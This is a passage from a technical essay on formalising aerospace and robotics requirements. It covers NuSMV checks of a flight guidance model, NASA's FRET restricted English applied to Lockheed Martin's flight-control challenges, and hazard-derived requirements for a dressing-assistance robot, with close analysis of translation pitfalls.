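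The other shape relates one state to the next. One requirement concerns the moment when this side's flight director (FD) cues are off and the autopilot (AP) comes on. In that case "the onside FD cues shall be displayed when the AP is engaged":

AG((¬cues ∧ ¬autopilot) → AX(autopilot → cues))

| Before the step | After the step | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Cues off, autopilot off | Cues on, autopilot on | Satisfied |
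| Cues off, autopilot off | Cues off, autopilot on | Broken |
| Cues off, autopilot off | Cues off, autopilot off | Satisfied |
| Cues off, autopilot on | Cues off, autopilot on | Satisfied |

The translation adds a condition that isn't in the English: the autopilot was off beforehand (¬autopilot). This makes "engaged" a trigger condition. Without the added term, "engaged" would be a holding condition, and the formula would reject the last row.

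These two shapes were enough because RSML-e computes the system's whole response to its inputs in a single step, and none of the requirements involved something happening "eventually". A requirement about the state at power-up needed no temporal operator, since NuSMV evaluates formulas from the starting states.

After corrections, NuSMV verified all 281 formulas in less than an hour on an ordinary desktop computer. The requirements overlap, so there were fewer than 281 independent checks. For example, the annunciation rule above implies four other published requirements about when the annunciations turn on and off. The team kept this overlap on purpose because engineers traditionally list how a function turns on, how it turns off and what must stay true in between. Engineers who saw the formulas beside the familiar sentences readily accepted the arrangement.

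The study also helps to separate the time spent translating requirements from the time spent building the model, which Rozier's figures on preparation time combined. At five minutes each, translating the 281 sentences would take about 23 hours. Building the model took several weeks, even though the team knew the system well and had specified it before.

### Errors in the English, the model and the formulas

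A counterexample from the checker showed only that the model and the formula disagreed. The team had to work out which one was wrong, and whether the mistake came from the English requirement.

The clearest mistake in the English concerned Heading Select. The original requirement stated that if the mode is off, "Heading Select mode shall be selected when the HDG switch is pressed". NuSMV found two exceptions: the backup side ignores the switch, and another event in the same step can override the switch press. The team rewrote the requirement to apply only to the active side, and only when no higher-priority event occurs at the same time. They thought the first change added little, since engineers already know how the backup side behaves. The second required them to define "higher priority". Both changes made the requirement fit the model, which is right only if the model's behaviour is what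 pilots need.

The errors in the model were more serious. The checker found input sequences, missed by simulation, that left two modes active at once, or none when one had to be. Many involved simultaneous inputs, such as a pilot pressing a switch just as the system locked on to a navigation signal. SCR avoids the problem by assuming that only one input changes at a time. Like the assumptions behind the A320's spoilers, this one is about the environment. It is false for a computer that samples all its inputs at regular intervals, unless engineers add something to enforce it. In the flight guidance model, 21 of the 41 inputs could change together in ways that mattered.

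The team solved this by ranking the events and having the model act only on the highest-ranked one. If one pilot presses the button for abandoning a landing while the other presses the flight director switch, the system responds to the first and ignores the second. Ignoring a navigation signal this way would have been dangerous, because the system might never act on it. For such inputs the team replaced "the signal has just arrived" with "the signal is present", so that the system responds at the first step with nothing more urgent to do. Miller and colleagues later remarked that they should probably have renamed the condition, because its name still began with "When_Event" although it no longer tested for an event.

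They also found that some events, such as a change of lateral mode and a change of vertical mode, could occur in the same step. The final ranking had three branches, the longest with eleven levels, and engineers who reviewed it found it easy to follow. Even so, Miller and colleagues wrote that without formal verification they could never have convinced themselves that the system was still safe when several inputs arrived together.

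The team reported that some formulas needed correcting, but published no example of one that misstated a correct sentence. The nearest case comes from their work with PVS, a theorem prover, which helps a person construct a proof and doesn't have to explore every state. They used it to look for causes of mode confusion, in which pilots believe the system is in a different mode from the one it is in. One theorem stated that pressing the flight director switch always turns the cues on or off, unless an event of higher priority occurs. The proof failed, and the conditions left unproved mentioned overspeed. The team found that the model ignores the switch when the aircraft is flying too fast and the cues are already on. They added this exception to the theorem, and PVS then completed the proof in under ten seconds. The original theorem had expressed a reasonable expectation about the switch, and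 whether the exception is acceptable is a question for pilots.

The lack of published translation errors is weak evidence that there were none. Model checking tends to catch formulas that demand too much, because the model violates them, but not formulas that demand too little. If the autopilot requirement had been meant as a holding condition, the published formula would be too weak, and NuSMV would have verified it anyway.

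Independent translations can expose such differences. In a NASA study of fault protection on the International Space Station, *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*, Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues asked four people to write the same English requirement as a table, and each table had a different meaning. The requirement was far less clear than any published from the flight guidance project. It strung together conditions with "and" and "or", and readers could not tell what the phrase "in two consecutive processing frames" referred to. The flight guidance sentences were shorter, and the team had already revised them alongside the model, so they were probably easier to translate consistently, though nobody reported testing this.

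### Why keep both the sentences and the model

Engineers have long disagreed about whether requirements should be lists of "shall" sentences or mathematical models. Miller and colleagues argue that the two serve different purposes, using the example of a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes items only at the top. One way to specify a stack is to list its properties, such as that reading the top right after adding an item returns that item. Another is to construct the stack from an array and a number that marks the top. The properties leave the programmer free to choose a design, but a list of them can contain gaps or contradictions. The construction defines a result for every case, but it pushes the programmer towards using an array.

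On this view, "shall" sentences are informal properties and an RSML-e model is a construction. Miller and colleagues recommend writing the sentences first, because engineers naturally write down their early ideas that way, then building the model and proving that it has the properties. If the model satisfies the formulas for all the requirements, the requirements don't contradict one another, which is hard to see by reading 281 sentences. But the model also defines behavior in situations that none of the sentences covers, and the only check on that behavior is an engineer noticing something odd in simulation or review.

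The other objection was cost. Miller and colleagues concede that formal verification looks expensive if a project builds a model only for that purpose. Their case for it depends on developers also needing the model for simulation and for generating code and tests.

### From a representative system to products

The model represented the mode logic of a typical regional jet, but no such product existed or was planned. It left out recovery from failed sensors, and Miller and colleagues did not claim that the specification was accurate or complete. As with the spoiler rule at Warsaw, the proofs cover only how the logic responds to its inputs, not whether those inputs match what the aircraft is doing.

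Rockwell Collins later used the method on a product. Engineers were adopting commercial modelling tools, chiefly Simulink and SCADE, so the researchers rebuilt their translators to accept those models instead of RSML-e. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes the results. The largest study covered software that decides which information appears on which cockpit screen, including after a screen or computer fails. The team checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. By the end, the product's own developers were rechecking the properties after every design change.

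They also explain the method with a microwave oven, whose door must always be closed while it is cooking. The checker returned a three-step counterexample, laid out as a small spreadsheet, in which the user presses start, the oven cooks, and the door opens but the oven keeps cooking. In the model, counting down the remaining time took priority over stopping for an open door, so the oven would have cooked until the time ran out. Swapping the two priorities fixed the error.

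One team wrote formulas and another wrote tests from the same requirements for a Lockheed Martin unmanned aircraft. The formulas exposed 12 errors and the tests none. The testers spent only about half as much time and were not running a full test programme, so this is weaker evidence for model checking than it appears. Three of the 12 errors came from requirements that the developers had not yet implemented, and none of the six errors that Lockheed Martin graded for severity could affect flight safety.

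A later study of the same type of aircraft changed a requirement to make it checkable. The software sends commands to six control surfaces, and its requirements described how the software and the aircraft should behave together, a combination too large for the model checker. After consulting the designers, the team instead checked that each command stayed within calculated limits. This exposed five design errors, but an aircraft can still fly badly when every command is within its limits.

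Miller and colleagues found that a day's training and occasional help were usually enough for developers to use the tools on models without much arithmetic. They knew of no way to measure whether a set of properties was complete. In their experience, checking a few properties always found errors, and checking more properties found more errors.

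## Ten Lockheed Martin flight-control problems put into restricted English

Specialists on the flight guidance project translated every sentence into a formula by hand. With FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, engineers write each requirement in FRETish, a restricted English in which every permitted sentence has one defined meaning, and the program produces the formula. The risk of a translation error moves to the step where somebody turns ordinary English into FRETish.

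Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (2020), tried FRET on requirements that its developers had not written. Lockheed Martin Aeronautics had published ten problems to measure how well formal tools handle typical flight-control software. Each has requirements in plain English and a model in Simulink, a program in which engineers draw control systems as connected blocks. The models range from 45 blocks, for a routine that integrates a signal, to 1,357, for a simulation of a DeHavilland Beaver, a single-engined propeller aircraft, with its autopilot. A control engineer, acting as domain expert, and a requirements specialist wrote the FRETish versions, and a verification specialist ran the checks. Several of the team also develop FRET, so the results show what expert users can do with it.

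### The fields of a FRETish sentence

At the time of the study, a FRETish sentence had up to six fields. The stopping requirement for an automated vehicle can use all of them.

| Field | Example | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (optional) | In driving mode | The stretches of time in which the requirement applies |
| Condition (optional) | when obstacle | The event that creates the duty |
| Component | the vehicle | The part of the system that has the duty |
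| Shall | shall | Marks the sentence as a requirement |
| Timing (optional) | within 2 seconds | When the response must come |
| Response | satisfy stopped | A true-or-false expression that must hold |

A requirement with no scope applies all the time. A scope can limit it to the time before, after, during or outside a mode. Scopes that begin with "only" are easy to misread. For example, "Only after arming mode shall the system eventually satisfy fired" forbids firing until arming mode has ended, but doesn't require the system to fire afterwards.

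The words "when", "if", "upon" and "where" are interchangeable in the condition field. Each introduces a trigger condition, so the obligation arises when the condition becomes true within the scope, or at the start of the scope if it is already true. The sentence in the table is therefore the trigger version of the stopping requirement, which lets a vehicle stop once and drive on.

FRETish now has ten timings, including "immediately", "always", "until" and "within" a number of time units. If the timing field is empty, FRET defaults to "eventually", so "the vehicle shall satisfy stopped" is true of a vehicle that stops once at the end of its journey. A deadline lapses if the scope ends first, so a vehicle that leaves driving mode one second after the obstacle appears does not violate the requirement by failing to stop. That may be right if a human driver has taken over, but whoever writes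 the requirement has to know the rule to decide.

Combining a condition with "always" is even riskier. Mavridou's 2022 tutorial, *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, introduces the FRETish fields with a Lockheed Martin requirement that the autopilot maintain altitude whenever the pilot has selected altitude hold. With shortened names, the FRETish version is "if selected the autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". In FRETish, "always" after a trigger means from that moment until the scope ends. This sentence has no scope, so once the pilot selects altitude hold, the requirement to maintain altitude never stops applying.

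| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude hold selected | no | yes | yes | no |
| English requires constant altitude | no | yes | yes | no |
| FRETish requires constant altitude | no | yes | yes | yes |

At moment 4 the pilot has switched altitude hold off, perhaps to land, but the FRETish sentence still forbids the aircraft to change altitude. *Let's speak FRETish* (Mavridou, 2024) avoids this problem in a later example by making the condition a holding condition inside the response, so that the autopilot "shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude". The two sentences look almost interchangeable, even to readers who know the tool well.

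A lighter alternative is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published in 2009. It offers five sentence templates. One is a plain "the system shall", and the others begin with "when" for an event, "while" for a state, "if … then" for unwanted behaviour and "where" for an optional feature. Separating "when" from "while" makes the author choose between a trigger and a continuing condition, a choice FRETish did not require until recently. According to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025), the five templates cover most high-level requirements. However, EARS is informal. It standardises sentence structure but doesn't define the words used, so a specialist who wants a formula still has to write one or use a separate tool. FRETish borrowed from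 EARS, but "where" means something different in each, so copying an EARS sentence into FRET can change its meaning.

### From a sentence to a formula

FRET classifies each sentence by its scope, condition and timing, a combination that Giannakopoulou and colleagues call a template key. FRET stores a formula, explanation and diagram for every key, so it only has to look them up and fill in the engineer's variable names. In 2020 there were eight scopes, two condition options (present or absent) and seven timings, which made 112 templates. Three timings added later raised the total to 160.

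Writing 160 formulas by hand would be error-prone, so NASA's program builds each one from its fields. Mavridou's 2024 slides show the steps for a requirement that applies in cruising mode and has "always" as its timing, where R is the response:

1. The program marks where each stretch of cruising begins: start = cruising ∧ ¬Y cruising. (Y means "at the previous moment".)
2. It marks the first moment after the stretch ends: end = ¬cruising ∧ Y cruising.
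3. "Always" requires R throughout the stretch, including its first moment: R S (R ∧ start). (S means "since".)
4. Checking this at every ending gives H(end → Y(R S (R ∧ start))). H, "historically", covers every moment of the trace up to its end. A further clause covers a stretch still in progress when the recording stops.
5. The program simplifies the result to H(cruising → R).

The short formula is true of exactly the same traces as the long one and is close to what a specialist would have written. Some templates simplify less well. The formula in the 2020 paper for a sentence with a mode, a trigger and "always" is about a dozen lines long, and few people could check it by reading.

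FRET therefore also explains each sentence in plain English and with a timeline diagram, where a grey box marks the mode and a green band marks when the response must hold. In its simulator, the user sets each variable to true or false at successive moments and immediately sees whether the requirement holds. NuSMV, the model checker from the flight guidance project, evaluates the formula on the user's trace. The simulator lets a control engineer judge traces without reading logic, but someone must first think of a trace that would reveal a mistake.

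### What the proof of the translation covers

An error in the stored formulas would affect everyone who uses FRET. NASA first tested the formulas by generating many traces and comparing their results with those of a separate program that works out the right answer for each trace. Because testing can miss cases, Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022) then used the theorem prover PVS to prove the translation correct in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*.

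They defined the meaning of a FRETish sentence as the set of traces that obey it. The scope divides a trace into intervals, the condition determines the trigger moments in each interval, and the timing determines where the response must hold after each trigger. Their main theorem is that a trace belongs to this set exactly when FRET's formula is true at the end of the trace. They proved it field by field, so adding a timing or scope requires only one new lemma instead of a new proof for each template that uses it.

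The work revealed two mistakes in the published description of how FRET builds its formulas. One formula left out the case where a mode is already on at the first moment of a trace. Another gave the wrong result for "eventually" when the mode it depended on never occurred. The program had neither mistake. The proof also exposed ambiguities in the diagrams, which NASA then corrected.

The theorem covers formulas about the past, evaluated over finite traces. FRET also produces formulas about the future and supports infinite traces, but Conrad and colleagues left both for later work. They did not prove that their definition matches the one FRET had used before, which relied on a graphical logic whose checking program nobody maintains any more, but they compared the two on 10,000 generated test cases. The translation from formulas to the code that a model checker reads also relies on tests, and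 Mavridou and colleagues report that these had found discrepancies.

The theorem doesn't cover features that NASA added after 2022 either. For the newest formulas, which can include probabilities, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues proved only that the output is well formed, and they tested its meaning on random models. The tests caught an error that these experienced logicians had missed. They had chosen the wrong one of two nearly identical settings that both looked plausible, so the formula would have imposed no requirement during a mode that never ended.

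Even a complete proof would show only that the formula matches the FRETish sentence. The altitude hold sentence would have passed this check, because FRET translates it faithfully.

### Four versions of one autopilot requirement

Requirement AP-003c concerns the Beaver autopilot's roll hold mode. If the aircraft is banked more than 30 degrees "at the time of roll hold mode engagement", the autopilot must set the reference (the bank angle it will hold) to 30 degrees in the same direction. In the table, "steep" means banked more than 30 degrees to either side, and "limited" means the reference is 30 degrees in the direction of the bank.

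| Version | FRETish, with shortened names | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If steep & engagement, autopilot shall immediately satisfy limited | When "steep & engagement" becomes true |
| 2 | Autopilot shall always satisfy (steep & engagement) → limited | At every moment when both are true |
| 3 | When in roll_hold mode, autopilot shall immediately satisfy steep → limited | At the first moment of the mode |
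| 4 | When in roll_hold mode, autopilot shall immediately satisfy steep → (reference = previous roll angle) | At the first moment of the mode |

Version 1 follows the English closely. When the researchers made its condition true at two consecutive moments in the simulator, FRET required the response only at the first. They had written a trigger condition when they wanted a holding condition. Version 2 moves the condition into the response, so that the requirement applies at every moment when the condition is true.

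Version 2 still had a problem, because none of the formulas defined whether "engagement" is true for one moment or for as long as the mode is on. Suppose an aircraft enters roll hold banked at 20 degrees, and a gust later tips it to 35. If "engagement" stays true while the mode is on, version 1 requires a new reference when the bank passes 30 degrees, and version 2 requires it for as long as the bank stays above 30. The English requires neither, because the moment of engagement has passed. If "engagement" is true for one moment only, versions 1, 2 and 3 agree.

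Version 3 moves the mode into the scope field, so FRET determines when the mode begins. Like version 1, it applies at a single moment, but that moment is now the start of the mode, and a change in the bank angle cannot trigger the requirement. It does not constrain what happens afterwards, so an autopilot that set the right reference for one reading and then dropped it would comply, unless another requirement forbade this.

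Others have translated AP-003c differently. Nejati and colleagues, who analysed the same Lockheed Martin models in 2019, required the reference to be 30 degrees whenever the roll angle was above 30. Mavridou and colleagues object that this ignores the moment of engagement. It also ignores banks to the left, which count as negative angles. Mavridou's 2022 tutorial shortens the English for teaching and leaves out "in the same direction", but still applies the rule to banks on both sides. Taken literally, its final FRETish sentence would make an aircraft banked 45 degrees to the left roll through level to 30 degrees on the right.

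### What the counterexample showed

The verification specialist checked version 3 with Kind 2, a model checker that can handle real numbers, and it returned a counterexample with two time steps.

| | 0 seconds | 0.025 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Roll angle (degrees) | 0 | −90 |
| Roll hold mode | off | on |
| Reference (degrees) | 3 | 0 |

The reference at the second moment should have been −30 but was 0, the roll angle one reading earlier. The team wrote version 4 to match the counterexample, and Kind 2 proved that version. They then checked the Simulink model to see why it used the earlier angle, and found a block that stores the roll angle until the mode comes on and then holds the last stored value.

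Besides the fraction of a second, version 4 has lost the 30-degree limit on the reference, because its formula uses that limit only to say when the rule applies. If the aircraft is banked at 45 degrees both just before and just after roll hold comes on, version 3 requires a reference of 30 degrees, while version 4 requires 45. Since Kind 2 proved version 4 for all inputs, the model must set the reference to 45 degrees in that case, and the autopilot would hold a bank that the original requirement was meant to prevent.

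The counterexample makes the missing limit easy to overlook. An aircraft that goes from level to 90 degrees in 0.025 seconds is rolling at ten full turns a second, which no Beaver can do. The checker could produce those numbers because the team analysed the roll autopilot without the physics of the aircraft. An engineer might reasonably dismiss the trace as impossible, or conclude that a delay of one reading hardly matters because a real aircraft rolls very little in that time. Either response would leave the missing limit in place. A trace with a steady bank of 45 degrees would have shown the problem clearly.

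Version 4 therefore fits the requirement to a faulty model. Proving it helped with diagnosis by confirming what the model does. Mavridou and colleagues blame an "incomplete/erroneous model" for the failure of version 3 and list AP-003c as invalid in their results, but they don't discuss the lost limit. In an ordinary project, a team under pressure could have filed version 4 as the corrected requirement and reported that the software satisfies it. The proof would have been sound, and only someone who knew why the limit was 30 degrees could have objected.

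### Two rules that conflict when the pilot takes control

Another Lockheed Martin problem describes an autopilot that can steer an aircraft away from obstacles. It moves between states named TRANSITION, STANDBY, NOMINAL and MANEUVER. Requirement FSM-002 tells it to go from TRANSITION to STANDBY when the pilot is in control. FSM-003 tells it to go from TRANSITION to NOMINAL when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. The researchers wrote both as holding conditions:

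H((state = TRANSITION ∧ pilot) → new_state = STANDBY)

H((state = TRANSITION ∧ supported ∧ good) → new_state = NOMINAL)

Kind 2 proved that the model satisfies FSM-002 and returned a counterexample to FSM-003. In the counterexample, the pilot is in control while the system is supported and the sensor data is good. The model goes to STANDBY, as FSM-002 requires, which violates FSM-003. No model could satisfy both requirements in this case, because each specifies a different new state.

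The two requirements are consistent, since any flight in which the pilot never takes control while the sensors are working well satisfies both. They are not realisable, because the autopilot must satisfy them whatever the pilot and the sensors do.

The team repaired FSM-003 by adding a condition, so that it applies only when the pilot is not in control:

H((state = TRANSITION ∧ supported ∧ good ∧ ¬pilot) → new_state = NOMINAL)

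The conflict disappears and the model satisfies both requirements. Adding ¬(supported ∧ good) to FSM-002 would also have removed the conflict, but by giving priority to the sensors instead of the pilot. The model gives the pilot priority, which sounds right, but the requirements don't always do so. Another one in the same set sends the autopilot from MANEUVER to STANDBY only if the pilot is in control and the sensor data is good. Logic can show that the English requirements leave this choice open, but someone who knows the aircraft has to decide.

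In 2020 the team found this conflict only because they had a model to check, but FRET now tests for realisability without one. Engineers declare each variable as an input, which the environment sets, or an output, which the system controls. FRET divides the requirements into groups that it can check separately. If a group is unrealisable, it finds a smallest set of requirements that conflict and plays a trace of the conflict in its simulator.

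Conflicts that unfold over time are harder to see by reading. *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose* (Katis, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) gives a pair of requirements with time limits for the same autopilot. One requires the autopilot to move from MANEUVER to STANDBY and stay there for five ticks (a tick is one step of the program). The other requires it to reach TRANSITION within five ticks. The requirements don't contradict each other at any single tick, but the autopilot cannot meet both if their conditions hold together.

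### Realisable and still wrong

The Lockheed Martin state requirements also don't define what happens when no condition for changing state holds. Pressburger, Katis and colleagues found the same gap in their own requirements in *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft* (2023). Their aircraft concept takes off on lifting rotors and cruises on its wings, and it should pass through two intermediate modes when changing from one to the other. They wrote a requirement for each permitted change, but none that forbade skipping the intermediate modes. The set was realisable, and in the trace FRET produced to show this, the aircraft went straight from wing-borne to rotor-borne flight at 120 knots.

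The team, which included three of FRET's developers, needed a requirement that the aircraft stay in its mode when no change is due. They wrote an "always" requirement about the previous moment: if the aircraft was wing-borne and had no reason to change, it is wing-borne now. The obvious sentence begins "when state = wing-borne & no exit condition" and requires the same state at the next moment. But "when" is a trigger, so that sentence keeps the aircraft in its mode for one step and then permits anything.

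They also used realisability checking to test a deadline. They assumed that the aircraft starts at 120 knots and changes speed by at most 10 knots per tick, and required it to reach rotor-borne flight within 10 ticks. FRET found this requirement unrealisable, but realisable with a deadline of 11 ticks. The aircraft needs ten ticks to slow to 20 knots, the speed at which it may switch, and one more to change mode. This result depends on declaring speed as an output. If speed were an input, the environment could hold the aircraft at 120 knots forever, and no deadline would be realisable. Declaring speed as an output assumes that the aircraft can always slow down as commanded, which might be false in a headwind or after a motor failure.

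### What happened to the 74 requirements

The team wrote 69 of Lockheed Martin's 74 requirements in FRETish and analysed 64 with Kind 2. A requirement is "valid" if Kind 2 proved that it holds for every input to the model, and "invalid" if Kind 2 found a counterexample.

| Problem | Requirements | Formalised | Analysed | Valid | Invalid | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for three redundant signals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
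| Autopilot states near obstacles | 13 | 13 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Signal integrator | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Control loop regulators | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Guidance towards a moving target | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Neural network | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Allocation of control surfaces | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Beaver aircraft with autopilot | 14 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Airspeed warning | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
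| Rotation of coordinates | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 69 | 64 | 23 | 23 | 18 |

Some of the 23 invalid results came from conflicting requirements or from the analysis rather than from faults in the models. Kind 2 cannot handle trigonometric functions, so the team let the cosine take any value between −1 and 1, and the checker produced counterexamples in which the cosine of zero was 0 instead of 1. Approximating square roots worked better and let the team prove two more requirements of the airspeed warning. Some of the 23 valid results may be vacuous, since the team found that one mode in the Beaver model could never occur, and any requirement about that mode would be satisfied automatically.

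All 18 undecided results came from models heavy in mathematics, where the checker reached no answer within the team's two-hour limit. The five Beaver requirements that the team formalised but didn't analyse concern the whole aircraft. In that model, several components depend on one another's values within a single step, which Kind 2's input language doesn't allow. Requirements about the roll autopilot alone took less than a second each to check.

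Writing the sentences was the more successful part of the exercise, but the team did not put five requirements into FRETish. One concerned behaviour outside the model, and the team judged another trivial. A third requires the integrator's output to be within 0.1 of 10 after 10 seconds of a constant input of 1.0. FRETish could not express this at the time because it had no way to say that a condition must last for a time before the response is due.

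The remaining two, EB-005 and EUL-005, were too unclear for the team to interpret, even with the control engineer's help. Unlike the other failures, these couldn't be fixed by improving the language. Whoever wrote them would have to explain what they mean, and the team was working from published documents. They count as unformalised in the totals, which is better than a formula based on a guess, as a hurried engineer or a language model that always returns an answer might have produced.

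The team used only 7 of the 112 templates. One of them, "the component shall always satisfy" some expression, accounted for about 75% of the formalised requirements. Most of these expressions have the form "if one thing holds, then another does", like the rules that dominated the flight guidance project. This repetition should make the language easier to learn. Giannakopoulou and colleagues report that developers on a NASA mission needed help at first but soon became effective, because their requirements also followed recurring patterns. But engineers still need some logic to write these sentences. To fill in the response field, they have to understand "if … then" as a logician does, including that it is true whenever the "if" part is false. Some requirements also took several sentences to express. One about multiplying two matrices became nine FRETish sentences, one for each number in the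 result.

### Which limits later versions removed

AP-003c needed the previous value of a variable, which FRETish couldn't express in 2020, so the team defined it outside the language. Later versions have built-in functions for this, and another called "persisted", which is true when a condition has lasted for a given number of steps. The integrator requirement can be expressed with "persisted", but not easily. At ten steps a second, 10 seconds is 100 steps. With an input of 1.0, each step adds 0.1, so the output reaches 10 only if the integrator started from zero. "After 10 seconds of computation" implies such a start, but "the input has been 1.0 for 100 steps" also covers an integrator that already held 5. That integrator would correctly reach 15 and violate the new requirement.

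In 2025, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues described the change that matters most for translation errors, a new word, "whenever", that introduces a holding condition. "Whenever obstacle the vehicle shall within 2 seconds satisfy stopped" now applies at every moment when there is an obstacle. The older words keep their trigger meaning, so an author still has to know that "when" and "whenever" differ. "Whenever" and a new field for probabilities raised the number of templates to 560. According to NASA's *FRET* page, version 3.0 of the tool also generates test cases from requirements, which may help users who can't think of a revealing trace.

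FRETish deadlines run from the present, so an engineer can write "within 2 seconds" but not "between half a second and 2 seconds from now" as a timing. Katis and colleagues report that the realisability checker doesn't support requirements that something must happen eventually, with no deadline. Users can arrange requirements as parents and children, but *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes these links as purely organisational, so FRET doesn't check that the child requirements together guarantee their parent.

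People still need time to agree on what requirements mean. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues worked with engineers from the aerospace company RTX to write 21 requirements for an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself. They needed about 30 hours of discussion over several months to confirm that the formulas matched the intended meaning, even though the engineers already knew formal logic. The engineers praised the tool and said it was quick to learn, but they singled out conditions and modes as the parts that a beginner's intuition gets wrong.

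## A robot that helps people dress: turning hazards into formal requirements

The requirements for a robot that helps people into a jacket began with a list of ways it could hurt or annoy them, whereas Lockheed Martin's engineers wrote requirements for controllers whose details they already knew, such as a bank limit of 30 degrees. In *Plenty to FRET About* (November 2026), a team at the University of Manchester turned 146 English requirements based on that list into 117 distinct FRETish ones. Some of the English requirements used words like "timely", which have no exact meaning until someone defines them.

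### The hazards behind the sentences

Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, compiled the list of hazards for Baxter, a two-armed research robot. They drew the dressing task as a flowchart and asked, for each step, what would happen if the robot omitted it, did it when it shouldn't, did it too early, did it too late, or got a value wrong. They found 105 hazards this way, then another 41 by going through the task again and asking what the user might do wrong, such as moving into the path of the robot's arm. Hazel Taylor and colleagues later used these hazards to write the 146 requirements in English.

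A requirement derived from a hazard comes with its reason, unlike the Mars Polar Lander's altitude rule. The Manchester team kept each requirement linked to its hazard throughout. But if a hazard is missing from the list, so are the requirements that would have come from it. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that their list left out harm to relatives or pets who come within the robot's reach. They also doubt that engineers alone can judge how repeated annoyance affects a user over months.

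### Two writers and two reviewers

A domain expert on the dressing robot first read all 146 sentences and explained the situations behind them. Two researchers then wrote the FRETish. One translated the 48 safety requirements while the other checked the translations, and they divided the rest. For every result, the domain expert judged whether it described the intended behaviour, and an expert on FRET judged whether the FRETish expressed that behaviour correctly.

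The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the domain expert about unclear sentences, or about four minutes for each of the 146 requirements. The RTX requirements mentioned earlier took nearly an hour and a half each, though the comparison is rough because that time went into confirming finished formulas. The Manchester team did not record how many points needed clarifying or how many drafts changed as a result, so readers cannot tell how often the writers had misread the English. The paper also mentions no review by carers or by people who need help dressing.

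### "Timely" and "high accuracy"

Under requirement R103, the robot must "perform corrective action in a timely manner" when such action is needed. The FRETish version sets a limit of 30 seconds. "Timely" also became 30 seconds in R94, but in R69 it became 5 ticks, or program steps. Under S07_a, the robot must detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy", which became a probability of at least 0.9 in FRETish.

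All these numbers came from the domain expert's experience of dressing experiments in the laboratory, which is a sensible source but doesn't explain why the numbers are right. The six seconds allowed for the incubator heater followed from how fast an incubator cools, so anyone could check the figure. The Manchester paper gives no such argument for 30 seconds, and the right limit depends on what needs correcting. A jacket held slightly too high can wait half a minute, but a sleeve pulling on a stiff shoulder needs correcting sooner. The team says that FRET can expose a vague word but can't choose the number, which people who know the domain must decide. FRET has a field for recording the rationale of each requirement, and if it is left empty, readers can't tell whether a number was measured or estimated.

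Someone also needs to be responsible for the units. FRET's formula for R103 contains F[0,30] without a unit, so the deadline is 30 seconds only if the trace has one reading per second. Similarly, we can't tell how long the user waits for "5 ticks" without knowing the length of a tick.

### Where the probability goes

Mavridou and colleagues extended FRETish in 2025 so that it could express conditions such as "with probability at least 0.9". The extension is meant for systems with noisy sensors or learned components, which cannot be guaranteed to be right every time. Extended FRETish translates into PCTL*, a logic for models in which each state leads to other states with stated probabilities. The formula P≥0.9[φ] is true in a state if the path taken from that state satisfies φ with probability at least 0.9.

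They considered three places for the new field. A probability at the front of the sentence would cover the whole requirement, including its condition. Suppose a potential collision arises in 5% of dressings and the robot never detects one. "With probability at least 0.9, the robot detects every potential collision" would still be true, because the other 95% of dressings contain no potential collision to miss. A probability directly before the response would apply to a statement such as "collision detected", which is either true or false in a given state, so its probability can only be 1 or 0. They therefore put the field before the timing, where it covers what happens after the condition arises.

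The dressing requirement follows this order, but its timing is "immediately":

P≥1[G(potential_collision → P≥0.9[collision_detected])]

"Immediately" refers to the present state, so the 0.9 again applies to a statement that is already either true or false. If a detector recognises 95% of potential collisions, then when a collision looms, the modelled robot enters a "detected" state with probability 0.95 and a "missed" state with probability 0.05. In the missed state, the probability that the collision is detected now is 0, so the formula is false. This detector therefore fails a requirement that was supposed to accept 90%, as does any detector that ever misses a collision. *Plenty to FRET About* presents the 0.9 as the minimum probability of detection, but under the definition of P it has no effect. Replacing "immediately" with "at the next timepoint" or "within 2 ticks" would make the 0.9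 matter, since the robot would then start from a state in which detection was still undecided.

This mistake makes the requirement too strict, so checking a realistic model of the robot, which the team has left for later, should reveal it. The intended meaning also deserves scrutiny, because if a dressing involves three potential collisions and the detector catches each with probability 0.9, independently, it misses at least one in about 27% of dressings. By comparison, some of RTX's requirements for detecting an obstruction on a runway use 0.9999.

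Even experts make mistakes when copying such numbers. The English version of one RTX requirement specifies a probability "greater than 0.99%", so a detector that missed 99 of every 100 obstructions would satisfy it. The FRETish version has 0.9999, which is probably what the engineers meant.

Mavridou and colleagues tested the extended language on 391 requirements from research papers, a public benchmark and RTX, and could express 334 of them, or 85%. Most of the failures came from limits that FRETish already had. Only 14 of the 334 used a scope, and half of those were among RTX's 21 requirements. RTX's engineers were surprised that so few did, because modes are common in control software. Requirements published in research papers may be simpler than the ones engineers work with.

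### One sentence into three, and two into one

Formalisation also changed how many requirements there were. The hazard "User obstructs path", numbered S17, came with a recommendation of three measures joined by "and/or": position tracking, a warning when the user crosses a set limit, and an emergency stop. The team split this into three requirements:

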